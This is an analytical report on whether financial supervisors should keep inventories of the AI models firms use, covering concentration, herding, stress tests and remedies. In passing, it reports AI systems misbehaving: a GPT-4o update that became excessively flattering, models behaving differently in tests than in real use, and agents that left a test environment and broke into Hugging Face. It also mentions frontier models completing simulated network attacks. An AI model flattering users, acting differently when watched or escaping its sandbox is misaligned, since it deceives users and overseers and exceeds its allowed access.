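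Developers can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, under the same name, and withdrew the update within days after finding that the model had become excessively flattering. A provider can also change the hidden instructions or safety filters around a model, and a version code may not reflect this.

Firms can detect some of these changes themselves. Suppose a lender reruns the same 500 old applications every night, and about five decisions normally differ from the night before because the model's answers vary slightly. If thirty differ one night, something has probably changed, even if the supplier hasn't announced anything. The lender might suspect its own software, but if ten lenders reported the same jump that morning, a supervisor would suspect the supplier.

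Some firms are largely outside a supervisor's reach. Institutions other than banks hold around half of financial assets, both in Britain and worldwide, according to the Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026). These institutions include insurers, whose supervisors could demand an inventory, but also hedge funds that may operate from another country. In a letter to Parliament, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Deputy Governor Sarah Breeden explains that the Bank occasionally meets market participants, including firms it does not regulate, to ask how they use AI. These meetings can reveal what traders are trying out, but they cannot replace an inventory.

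### August 2007: many models, one trade

In the week of 6 August 2007, some American hedge funds that chose shares by computer suffered sudden, severe losses, although the stock market rose slightly. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They did not have the funds' trading records, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it bought the shares that had done worst the day before and bet against those that had done best.

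The strategy lost about 6.9% from Tuesday to Thursday, then gained 5.9% on Friday. Many such funds borrowed money to make larger bets. A fund that used each dollar of its own capital to hold four dollars of shares and bet against another four would have lost roughly a quarter of its capital in those three days.

Khandani and Lo suggested that at least one large fund or trading desk had sold its portfolio in a hurry, possibly to raise cash after losses in a different market. Its sales pushed prices against other funds with similar holdings, and some of those funds then hit their loss limits and had to sell too. The rebound on Friday fits this account, since prices recover when forced selling stops. It remains a hypothesis because they inferred the sales from prices and fund returns.

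An inventory would probably not have given much warning. The funds had largely built their own models, so a supervisor searching for a common developer would have found little. The data-sources field would have shown that the funds used similar data on share prices and company accounts, but so did most professional investors. Recording each model's objective and time horizon would have helped more, because the supervisor could have found a cluster of funds making similar bets.

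Even then, the list would not have shown how much each fund held, how much it had borrowed or how quickly it might have to sell. Many funds might also have been missing from it, because in 2006 a US court had struck down a rule requiring most hedge fund advisers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The 2007 case is evidence against relying on an inventory to detect herding, but weaker evidence against having an inventory at all. In 2007 each fund needed its own specialists to build a model. If funds now get similar strategies by asking one developer's model similar questions, an inventory would show part of the common cause, the shared model, but not the funds' holdings or debt.

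### July 2024: common software, but not an AI failure

The CrowdStrike outage is almost the reverse case, because the firms shared a supplier but were not making similar decisions. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its Falcon security software that crashed millions of Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many customers had to repair machines by hand. The ESRB cites estimates that the outage cost the large American companies in the Fortune 500 more than $5 billion.

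Falcon might have appeared on a list of AI models, because it uses machine learning to detect attacks and the FSB suggests that authorities keep registers of AI used for cyber defence. But a bank could just as reasonably have classed it as ordinary security software and left it out. The crash occurred because the update contained detection rules that called for 21 input values and the software supplied only 20. The output of a machine-learning model played no part. Even a bank that had recorded Falcon's machine-learning model and version would have had no record of the file that caused the crash.

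A supplier register would have been more useful than an AI inventory, because a supervisor could have searched the register for CrowdStrike's customers. Widening the AI inventory to include all software that many firms share would make it a much larger project. It seems more practical to keep the inventory narrow and give each supplier the same code in both the inventory and the register.

AI can also make this kind of accident more likely in software that contains no AI. In its July report, the Bank of England explains that the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, can find security flaws much faster than people. Firms then have more repairs to install and less time to test them. In May 2026, for example, the security company Palo Alto Networks released fixes for 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities, compared with fewer than five in a normal month. Frontier models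 had found most of them.

Installing security patches slowly is dangerous too, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. The ESRB reports that the newest models can shorten the time between the first attack and widespread automated attacks from weeks to hours. In one simulated attack on a company network, models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of the 32 steps on average, while the latest models completed all of them. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result does not show that the models could break into a well-protected bank.

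The Bank of England describes three possible outcomes, without predicting which is most likely. In the best case, firms use AI to find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, but they come to rely on a handful of developers for their defences. An inventory could reveal this dependence. In the middle case, large firms protect themselves well but are still disrupted through problems at smaller shared suppliers, in common software components, or at energy and telecoms companies. An AI inventory would include few of these. In the worst case, unrepaired flaws pile up and attackers exploit similar ones at several firms at once.

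European authorities have become more worried as well. The ESRB's board raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk to "severe" in June (ESRB, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system*, 2026). On 31 July, the three European supervisory authorities issued a joint statement on a consistent, risk-based approach to the problem (A&O Shearman, *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models*, 2026). The ESRB expects DORA's registers to help, but some institutions don't have to keep one, and the ESRB warns that the registers may miss underlying technology and open-source components further down the supply chain.

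### Giving every firm the same test

A supervisor can learn more about how firms' systems behave by giving each one the same scenario and comparing the answers. The test would cover the whole system, including the firm's instructions, data and limits as well as the underlying model.

For lending, the supervisor could send two lenders the same 1,000 invented applications, all from borrowers who ought to qualify. Suppose each tool wrongly rejects 100 of them. If the errors were unrelated, both tools would reject about 10 of the same people. If they both reject 40, the correlation between their errors is

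(0.04 − 0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.33

The supervisor can calculate the correlation between lenders' mistakes about individual borrowers without knowing which models the lenders use or waiting years for real failures. This differs from the correlation between whole tools failing in the same year and can't simply replace it, but it would show which pairs of lenders deserve a closer look.

For trading, the supervisor would give each fund's system the same news and prices and record the orders it would place. The supervisor would need to add up the amounts sold as well as count the funds selling, because ten small funds can all sell and barely move the market.

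Banking supervisors have long done a version of this. EU law requires banks with approved internal models to run them on common test portfolios, and the EBA and national authorities compare the results at least once a year. They look for banks whose estimates differ from their peers' without good reason, particularly banks that may be holding too little capital. Supervisors could use similar results to find models that agree too closely. These two aims conflict somewhat, because a bank that is repeatedly questioned about unusual estimates has a reason to make its model more like everyone else's.

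For AI trading systems, this work is still mostly experimental. In October 2025 the FSB had neither direct measures of how AI models interact nor stress-test results to draw on. The BIS has since begun trying to develop such measures with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which portfolio managers that run on language models face the same conditions as managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to find out what makes the managers' decisions more or less correlated, and they plan to explore ways to influence the managers' behaviour.

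The project began in June 2026 and is a proof of concept, so supervisors can't yet use it to learn how firms' own systems would behave. Its simulated managers may have different data, instructions and limits from those of real funds. A supervisor would eventually need to test the funds' own systems. Funds may be reluctant to allow this because their instructions are valuable trade secrets, but the supervisor could let each fund run the test itself and report only its orders.

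Tests of this kind can also mislead. In a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), the deputy governor pointed to evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use. Firms could also tune their systems to a scenario they had seen before, so supervisors would have to keep changing it.

### Stress tests that include the whole market

A scenario run only once leaves out how each firm reacts to what the others do. To capture these reactions, the Bank of England ran its first system-wide exploratory scenario, which finished in 2024, in rounds. About fifty banks, insurers, funds and other market participants reported what they would do in a sudden market shock. The Bank then worked out the combined effect of their plans, revised the scenario and asked them to respond again.

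The exercise showed that some funds were counting on short-term loans that banks would not have been willing to make. No list of models would show this kind of mismatch, and neither the funds nor the banks could have found it alone. The Bank has since been exploring changes to the market in which investors borrow against British government bonds, and it is running a second exercise on private credit and other risky lending.

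In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026) urged the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for market shocks driven by AI. The committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see approach", and at the time neither ran AI-specific cyber or market stress tests, according to the trade publication Mortgage Solutions (Sagar, 2026, *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*).

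The committee published the authorities' replies on 16 April, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In the Bank's reply, Breeden rejected the "wait-and-see" description but agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable. She listed three pieces of work: scenarios for how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and markets, AI scenarios in cyber and operational tests, and simulations of herding among AI traders.

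Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) emphasised the work on herding, but that work uses simulated traders. None of the three, as Breeden described them, would test real firms' trading systems against a shock caused by other firms' AI, so the Bank did not fully accept the committee's proposal. It had some reason to hold back, because its Financial Policy Committee, which monitors the stability of the whole system, had found no evidence that firms were using generative or agentic AI in a way that posed systemic risk. In July, trading firms were still using more autonomous AI mainly for research, coding and surveillance. A full market test might have found little in 2026, although it could have established a baseline for later years.

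Work on cyber disruption has moved faster. A British group of authorities and financial firms has published two severe but plausible scenarios that firms can use in their own exercises, both involving attackers who use new AI technology. In a letter of 9 July, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey (2026), told the committee that system-wide cyber tests would probably have to give more weight to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through their technology suppliers. An inventory would help design such a test by identifying a model that many firms actually depend on.

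Market tests will have to change if firms hand more decisions to AI. So far, people at each firm have estimated how it would respond to a scenario. If an AI agent makes the decision in seconds, its manager may guess wrong, so the firm would have to run the agent in the scenario instead. Breeden raised the possibility of a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation in which authorities could study how participants interact. Its results would depend heavily on whether the simulated firms behaved like the real ones.

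That is partly why the Bank asks in its July report whether regulators have the "visibility, indicators, and intervention mechanisms" to contain collective behaviour. It leaves the question open and has asked its staff to study agentic trading and payments in more depth.

### Trades and holdings

Records of trades and holdings would have helped most in August 2007. Suppose a fund could sell all its shares in two days without exceeding a tenth of normal trading volume. If twenty funds had the same holdings and together kept to that limit, they would need forty days to sell everything. A supervisor with all twenty funds' records could work this out, but a risk manager who saw only one fund's records would still expect to sell in two days.

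Supervisors have much more of this information than in 2007. Since 2012, many advisers to American hedge funds have reported their funds' borrowing and broad exposures to the SEC in a confidential filing called Form PF. The filing generally groups holdings into categories, so it could show that many funds had borrowed heavily to bet on shares, but not that they held the same shares.

Authorities can identify some risks without an AI inventory. In its July report, the Bank of England warned that a small number of hedge funds pursue similar strategies with a lot of borrowed money in several countries' government bond markets. After conflict broke out in the Middle East in February 2026, hedge funds cut their positions and amplified the movements in British government bonds. The Bank could identify this danger without knowing whether AI had suggested any of the trades.

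Holdings data can show a dangerous overlap between funds, but not what caused it. If twenty funds sell the same bond, they may share a model, or they may have reached the same sensible conclusion about inflation. The FSB suggests using methods such as regression and network analysis to look for links between AI adoption and price movements, but warns that firms disclose little about their AI and that cause and effect are hard to separate.

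The EU already collects some of the data it would need to connect trades with models. Since 2018, investment firms there have had to report most trades in shares and bonds by the end of the next working day, and to identify the person or algorithm responsible for each investment decision. Firms make up their own codes for algorithms, so two firms using the same language model would report unrelated codes. If an inventory matched each code to the underlying model, a supervisor could check how often systems built on one model bought or sold together, compared with other systems trading the same assets. That would come fairly close to measuring herding directly, though the supervisor would still need to rule out common news and common instructions as explanations.

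### Incident reports

Authorities could also look for common causes in incident reports. The FSB's Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE) would let a firm describe an incident the same way to different authorities, but each authority decides whether to adopt it. For AI, the FSB proposes counting incidents at outside providers as well as those inside firms, such as model configuration errors and data leaks.

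Like the incident reports that DORA already requires, FIRE would reveal outages more readily than wrong answers. Suppose each of the thirty-three lenders in the earlier example wrongly rejects 60 loan applicants in a month, and lenders only have to report errors that affect at least 500 customers. None would have to file a report, even though together they wrongly rejected 1,980 people.

A lower threshold for reporting errors in shared models would help, but a lender can only report errors it notices, and it rarely learns whether someone it rejected would have repaid. Supervisors may therefore find a lending error that several firms share sooner by sending lenders test applications than by waiting for incident reports. Comparing customer complaints across lenders could also help.

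### What the providers know

The company that runs a model has the best record of when customers use it and which version they get. Those records could correct an out-of-date inventory, reveal an unannounced update or show a sudden rush of requests from trading firms. A supervisor could learn a lot from daily request totals for each version, without reading any customer's questions.

Authorities seem to have made little use of this source. The FSB encourages them to use information from vendors, but its main examples of public and vendor data are business surveys, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and reports of cyber incidents. None of these records how often firms use a model. Researchers have used public reports of ChatGPT outages to study trading, but those reports show when the service failed, not who was using it. Since 2025, Anthropic has published studies of the tasks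 people give its models. These studies group use by task and occupation and do not identify individual financial firms.

Providers' records also have gaps. A developer may know that a software company made a million requests but not which banks' customers those requests concerned. If customers reach the model through a cloud platform, the cloud company may hold the records instead. If a fund runs an open-weight model on its own computers, nobody sends the developer usage figures. Even when the developer can see a fund's request to analyse a share, it can't see whether the fund then bought the share.

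A supervisor could check how complete an inventory is with just a count of a model developer's customers. If forty firms list a model but its developer has fifty-five financial firms as direct customers, at least fifteen are missing from the list. The supervisor could ask those firms whether they overlooked a use, considered it too minor to report, or didn't know about it.

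## What could supervisors do with the information, and is it worth the cost?

In the six-lender country, the inventory showed that model M1 supports 65% of lending and that lenders D and F would have no working tool without it. A supervisor who knows this could publish the figure, order some lenders to use a different model, or do something in between. Stronger measures could reduce the shared dependence more, but would do more harm if the supervisor had misjudged the danger.

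### Publishing the findings

Supervisors can usually publish totals under their existing powers. EU banking law, for example, lets them release confidential information in summary form if readers can't identify individual banks. The Bank of England already publishes the combined share of the top suppliers in its AI survey, and the committee that advised the Reserve Bank of India wanted a repository of aggregate figures.

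Publishing the figures could lead more firms to adopt the model the sector already relies on most. A small lender that reads that 65% of lending relies on M1 may decide that M1 is the safe choice, partly because nobody will blame it for choosing what others chose. Attackers would also learn which model to study.

A private message to each firm might achieve more. Lender D believes it has a backup, and the supervisor could tell it that the backup also runs on M1. D could then fix the problem without an order.

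### Asking exposed firms for a way out

DORA requires firms to have exit strategies for technology services that support critical or important functions, so EU supervisors could ask exposed lenders for their plans straight away. American examiners could ask too, but US guidance on suppliers does not have the force of law.

Firms and authorities disagree about what a realistic plan looks like. In its June 2026 draft, the FSB suggested that a firm could carry on an AI-enabled service by hand. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a trade association with about 400 members, says in its *Response to Consultation* that this may be unrealistic for high-volume work because firms don't keep spare staff for it. The arithmetic supports the IIF. If a bank's AI reads 20,000 documents a day, and a person needs six minutes for each, the bank would need 250 extra people to replace it. The IIF's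 members rely instead on being able to move their data to another provider.

Firms may also want to leave a provider that works well but has raised its prices. ICI Global, which represents investment funds, asked the FSB to treat technical and economic dependence as separate risks. A fallback that takes six months to set up might be good enough for a price rise but useless in an outage.

A supervisor with an inventory could ask more specifically for a fallback that runs on a different underlying model. If D and F both arranged one on M2, every lender would have a tool within two weeks of M1 failing. But the share of lending that depends on M2 would rise from 35% to 70%, so the supervisor would also have to ask M2's developer whether it could handle the increase.

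### Dealing with the provider

Supervisors can oversee a provider directly where the law allows it. In the EU and Britain, the provider must first be designated as critical. Under DORA, the lead overseer can impose daily penalties on a provider that withholds information, but its recommendations about risk are not binding. As a last resort, national authorities can make firms suspend their use of the provider's service. Suspending the use of M1 would cause the outage the authorities feared, because four lenders would lose their tools at once.

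Cecchetti and colleagues, the ESRB's scientific committee, doubt that DORA is enough. They say its oversight of critical providers is limited to cloud computing and aimed at resilience, not at the systemic risks that the providers create. Their description of its scope seems too narrow, because the first designated companies include network providers and data centre operators. Their point about systemic risk is more persuasive, because a model can run without interruption and still misjudge the same borrowers at every lender that uses it.

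The committee suggests that AI providers should lose money when their systems cause harm. A developer that had to compensate wrongly rejected borrowers would have a stronger reason to test an update. The law would need to be much clearer about who is responsible for an AI system's mistakes. The committee also warns that insurers might sell protection against such claims, in which case the risk could build up at a few insurers instead.

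Oversight could also increase concentration. Banks may treat a designated provider as officially approved and move more of their work to it, although designation means only that the provider's failure would be serious.

### Why firms won't diversify unprompted

Suppose ten banks all use model A, which fails for all its users at once in 1% of years. Each of several rival models fails in 1.5% of years, independently of the others. A bank loses £10 million when its model fails. For every pair of banks whose models fail in the same year, customers and other firms also lose £10 million, because they have fewer working banks to turn to.

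A bank that switches from model A to a rival raises its own expected loss by £50,000 a year, but saves everybody else about £890,000 a year because it no longer fails at the same time as the other nine. The switch is clearly worthwhile for the country, but the bank pays for it and gets none of the benefit. Its shareholders could reasonably object, and a microprudential examiner might too, since the bank would be replacing a good model with a worse one.

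The result depends on numbers nobody has measured. If each pair of failures cost other people £500,000 instead of £10 million, the bank's switch would save them only about £44,000, and the country would be better off if all ten stayed with model A. The same is true if the rival fails in 95% of the years when model A does.

### Charging for concentration

For this kind of problem, economists usually recommend making the firm pay for the harm it imposes on others. Supervisors could do this for banks through capital requirements, which set how much of a bank's funding must come from shareholders.

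Cecchetti and colleagues believe existing tools are "likely sufficient" to keep the financial system resilient, though authorities may need to recalibrate them. They suggest adjusting capital and liquidity requirements and the rules on large exposures, and raising the requirement for an individual bank that uses or oversees AI imprudently. But they concede that dealing with provider concentration and model uniformity "may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework".

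A capital add-on for imprudence would not apply to the ten banks, because each has prudently chosen the most reliable model. The large-exposure rules limit how much a bank can lose if a borrower or trading partner defaults, not how much of its work depends on one supplier. The international formula for operational-risk capital uses a bank's income and, in some countries, its past losses, so a bank must hold the same capital however many others use its model. Supervisors would probably need new rules to require extra capital for a shared model.

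Capital would help a bank survive the losses from a failed payment system but would not get payments moving again. A charge could also raise the expected loss to other people. If all ten banks moved from model A to the same rival, that loss would rise from £4.5 million to £6.75 million a year, because the banks would still fail together, and more often. Banks would have a reason to describe a fine-tuned copy as their own model, and some lending might move to firms that don't face bank capital rules.

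### Requiring different models

A supervisor could go further and limit the share of a market that may depend on any one model. The main support for this is theoretical, including Nagaraj and Lee's argument that only reducing shared dependence can lower the floor on common losses. Cecchetti and colleagues do not propose a diversity quota. The FSB states that its sound practices are not intended to influence firms' choice of AI technology. A supervisor can stop a bank from using an unsafe model, but would probably need new legislation to force it to give up a sound one because too many others use it.

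A limit on how much lending one model may support might achieve little in the six-lender country. Suppose no model may support more than 50% of lending, so lender C, with 15%, has to move from M1 to M2. With the correlations used earlier, the standard deviation of the share of lending affected falls by only about 0.05 percentage points, from 8.8%. If C's new tool fails in 2.5% of years instead of 2%, the average share of lending affected rises, and the standard deviation rises to 8.9%.

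Diversity does better if the two models fail independently, because the standard deviation then falls from 7.8% to 7.7%, even with C's weaker tool. The limit also helps more with outages than with errors, because losing M1 would at first stop 50% of lending instead of 65%.

The limit would also be awkward to enforce. C's vendor, V2, chooses the model inside C's tool. If V2 moved its product to M2, lender D would move as well, and M2 would then support 62% of lending and break the same limit. The supervisor would also have to choose which lender moves and defend that choice to that lender's rejected applicants.

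Supervisors would also need to decide what counts as a different model. Under a rule that counted developers, the Google and Writer models in Kim and colleagues' tests would count as different, even though they nearly always agreed when both were wrong. A better rule would use shared tests to measure how often models err together, but a developer's update could then put a bank in breach overnight.

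Requiring a different model for the fallback seems easier to defend than requiring one for everyday use. The bank keeps its best model on ordinary days, and its only added cost is maintaining and testing the second one. The fallback protects the bank against an outage, but not against an error that nobody has noticed.

### Remedies for synchronised selling

Model diversity helps even less when the danger comes from automatic selling. Kohli tested several remedies in the October 2026 simulation of wealth-management agents. The table shows how much each remedy changes the market fall caused by the agents' own trading in the worst 1% of five-day periods. The agents hold 5% of the market, and about 80% of them use one provider.

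| Remedy | Change in the worst-case fall |
|---|---|
| Ten model providers of equal size | About 0% |
| Advice that depends more on each client's circumstances | +3% to +6% |
| Random variation added to each agent's opinions | 0% to +12% |
| Orders spread over five days | −24% |
| Orders spread over ten days | −36% |
| Different risk-limit settings for different clients | −52% |
| A temporary cap on the agents' trading when it surges | −27% to −59% |
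| Five-day orders, varied settings and a medium cap together | −63% |

The remedies that change when and how agents sell are much more effective than those that change what agents believe, which do little or make things worse. Random variation is particularly wasteful because the agents keep trading on noise, which costs their clients money.

The strictest cap gave the largest reduction of any single remedy, but it was in force on 54% of days, which makes it more like a permanent restriction than an emergency measure. In the combined package, the cap was needed on only 0.7% of days. The package reduced the worst-case fall by 59–70% under fourteen alternative sets of assumptions, and Kohli found no measurable cost to clients from it.

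The right remedy also depends on the rule that triggers the selling. When all agents used a volatility target, varying the settings cut the worst-case fall by 65%, and slowing orders cut it by 19%. When all agents used a drawdown control, slowing orders cut the worst-case fall by 34%, but varying the settings had no clear effect. A supervisor would therefore need to know which risk rules firms use.

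When Kohli replayed the 2020 crash with the agents holding 10% of the market, the package reduced the extra fall the agents caused from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5. The margin of error on the 2.5 figure was about as large as the figure itself. The simulation also leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' slower orders and sell ahead of them.

Spreading orders over five days could conflict with client protection. A risk limit exists to get a client out of a falling market, and the delay leaves some of the client's money in it for longer. Clients may do better on average because the market falls less, but an adviser would still have to explain the delay to a client who lost money.

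Authorities have some relevant powers. EU trading venues must already be able to halt or restrict trading after a sharp price move, and Cecchetti and colleagues suggest that such circuit breakers may need to cover more of the market and act more often. They warn that a badly designed circuit breaker could drive trading to other countries. A cap that applied only to AI agents would also need a reliable way to identify their orders.

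### What industry asked the FSB for

The FSB (2026) lists more than 120 published responses to its June consultation on sound practices. Banks, trade associations, software companies and individuals replied, but none of the best-known foundation-model developers is on the list. The consultation was about how firms should manage AI, not a sector-wide inventory, so most respondents had no reason to argue for or against one.

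Industry bodies broadly wanted the FSB to keep its practices flexible. UK Finance (2026) supported the approach and proposed no additional requirements. GFMA, which represents firms in global financial markets, asked in its *Response to Consultation* for practices that stay principles-based, proportionate and technology-neutral. The MFA, which represents hedge funds and similar managers, wanted the practices to build on firms' existing frameworks instead of duplicating them, and asked for changes to the text on dependence and concentration. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) asked for more consistency between countries, which would also make records easier to combine.

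The IIF came closest to opposing an inventory. It asked the FSB to present its case studies of firms' AI inventories as examples, not as a preferred model. It also opposed separate rules for AI and a new category of AI incident reports, arguing that rules on data protection, operational risk and suppliers already apply to AI, and that firms would rather manage risks than reconcile different rulebooks.

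However, the IIF also provided some of the best evidence that firm-by-firm management has limits. In its surveys, the share of financial firms that use third parties to develop AI rose from 53% in 2023 to 87% in 2026. Most firms had limited access to suppliers' model designs, training data and updates, and could not test performance independently. The IIF added that individual firms often cannot see suppliers further down the chain, and asked the FSB to distinguish one firm's reliance on a few providers from concentration across the sector.

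Ekrem N, an individual respondent, made the most direct case for collecting the data. Ekrem N argued that a firm can map its own dependencies but has "no way of knowing what its competitors have built on", and urged the FSB to consider whether supervisors are better placed to collect data on foundation models for the whole sector. Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, similarly called the FSB's list of risks comprehensive "at the level of the individual institution" in its *Response to Consultation*.

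### The attorneys general and the federal agencies

On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general, nearly all from US states, called on Congress to regulate AI quickly. In *26 state attorneys general call on Congress to rein in AI*, Tyson (2026) reports that they warned of a threat to the financial system, critical infrastructure and national security. Their main evidence was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face.

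The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026) calls for expert federal oversight of safety testing, a government-led response to incidents with public findings, and safety leaders who can make decisions without pressure for profit. It also calls for international cooperation on the pace of AI and for states to keep their own laws. These demands concern the companies that develop AI and do not include an inventory of the models that financial firms use. Public findings about a faulty model would help a bank supervisor only if the supervisor knew which banks used it.

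Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the attorneys general's letter with the federal banking agencies' decision to leave agentic AI out of their guidance. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks must still address the risks. The speed of change is a fair reason for supervisors not to tell banks exactly how to test an agent, but a weaker reason not to ask which model it runs on, because a bank can answer that without an agreed testing method.

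### The case against a compulsory inventory

Many authorities prefer, with good reason, to use their existing frameworks. A payment outage harms a bank's customers equally whether a language model or a flooded data centre caused it. A separate form for AI could also lead to arguments about what counts as AI. A supervisor could avoid most of these problems by adding fields for the underlying model and version to an existing supplier register, though the register would also need entries for models that firms build or download themselves.

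Out-of-date records are a more serious objection because supervisors may trust them. A supervisor who sees no concentration in the inventory may stop looking, even if a vendor changed its model last month or the real danger comes from funds' loss limits. Short notices from vendors would help supervisors track model changes but would not reveal the danger from loss limits. Publishing the proportion of "unknown" entries beside every result would also help.

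A central inventory could attract attackers. The IIF raised a related concern, that reports of unfixed security flaws would collect sensitive information in one place. Even an inventory that listed no flaws could serve as a list of targets. For some purposes, supervisors don't need an inventory. Kohli proposes that investment platforms add up their clients' trades and combine the totals under encryption, with a little random noise to hide individuals. In the simulation, a trading cap based on these totals worked as well as one based on exact data when the totals covered ten million clients. With only 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days. Supervisors also couldn't use such totals to identify which lenders to warn about a faulty update.

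Supervisors may also lack the staff to use what they collect. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that authorities have tight budgets and compete for AI experts with banks, hedge funds and technology companies. They suggest that EU authorities pool their resources and, ideally, develop their own AI systems. Without such systems, a supervisor might analyse the inventory with the same model that most of its banks depend on.

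Whether the inventory is worth its cost depends heavily on how long firms take to fill it in. Suppose 1,000 firms each report ten use cases, each entry takes three hours a year at £80 an hour, and the supervisor spends £1 million a year on staff. The inventory would then cost £3.4 million a year. If a serious shared failure would cost £500 million and happens once in twenty years, the expected loss is £25 million a year, so the inventory would break even by preventing about 14% of that loss. But if each entry took thirty hours, because firms had to chase suppliers for answers and resubmit rejected files, the inventory would cost £25 million a year and would have to prevent the whole expected loss to break even.

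All of these figures are assumptions, and the cost of a shared failure is the hardest to estimate. The reporting time is easier to measure, because a supervisor could try the form on twenty firms and their vendors before making it compulsory. The early DORA filings suggest that this time would depend as much on file formats and company codes as on the AI itself.
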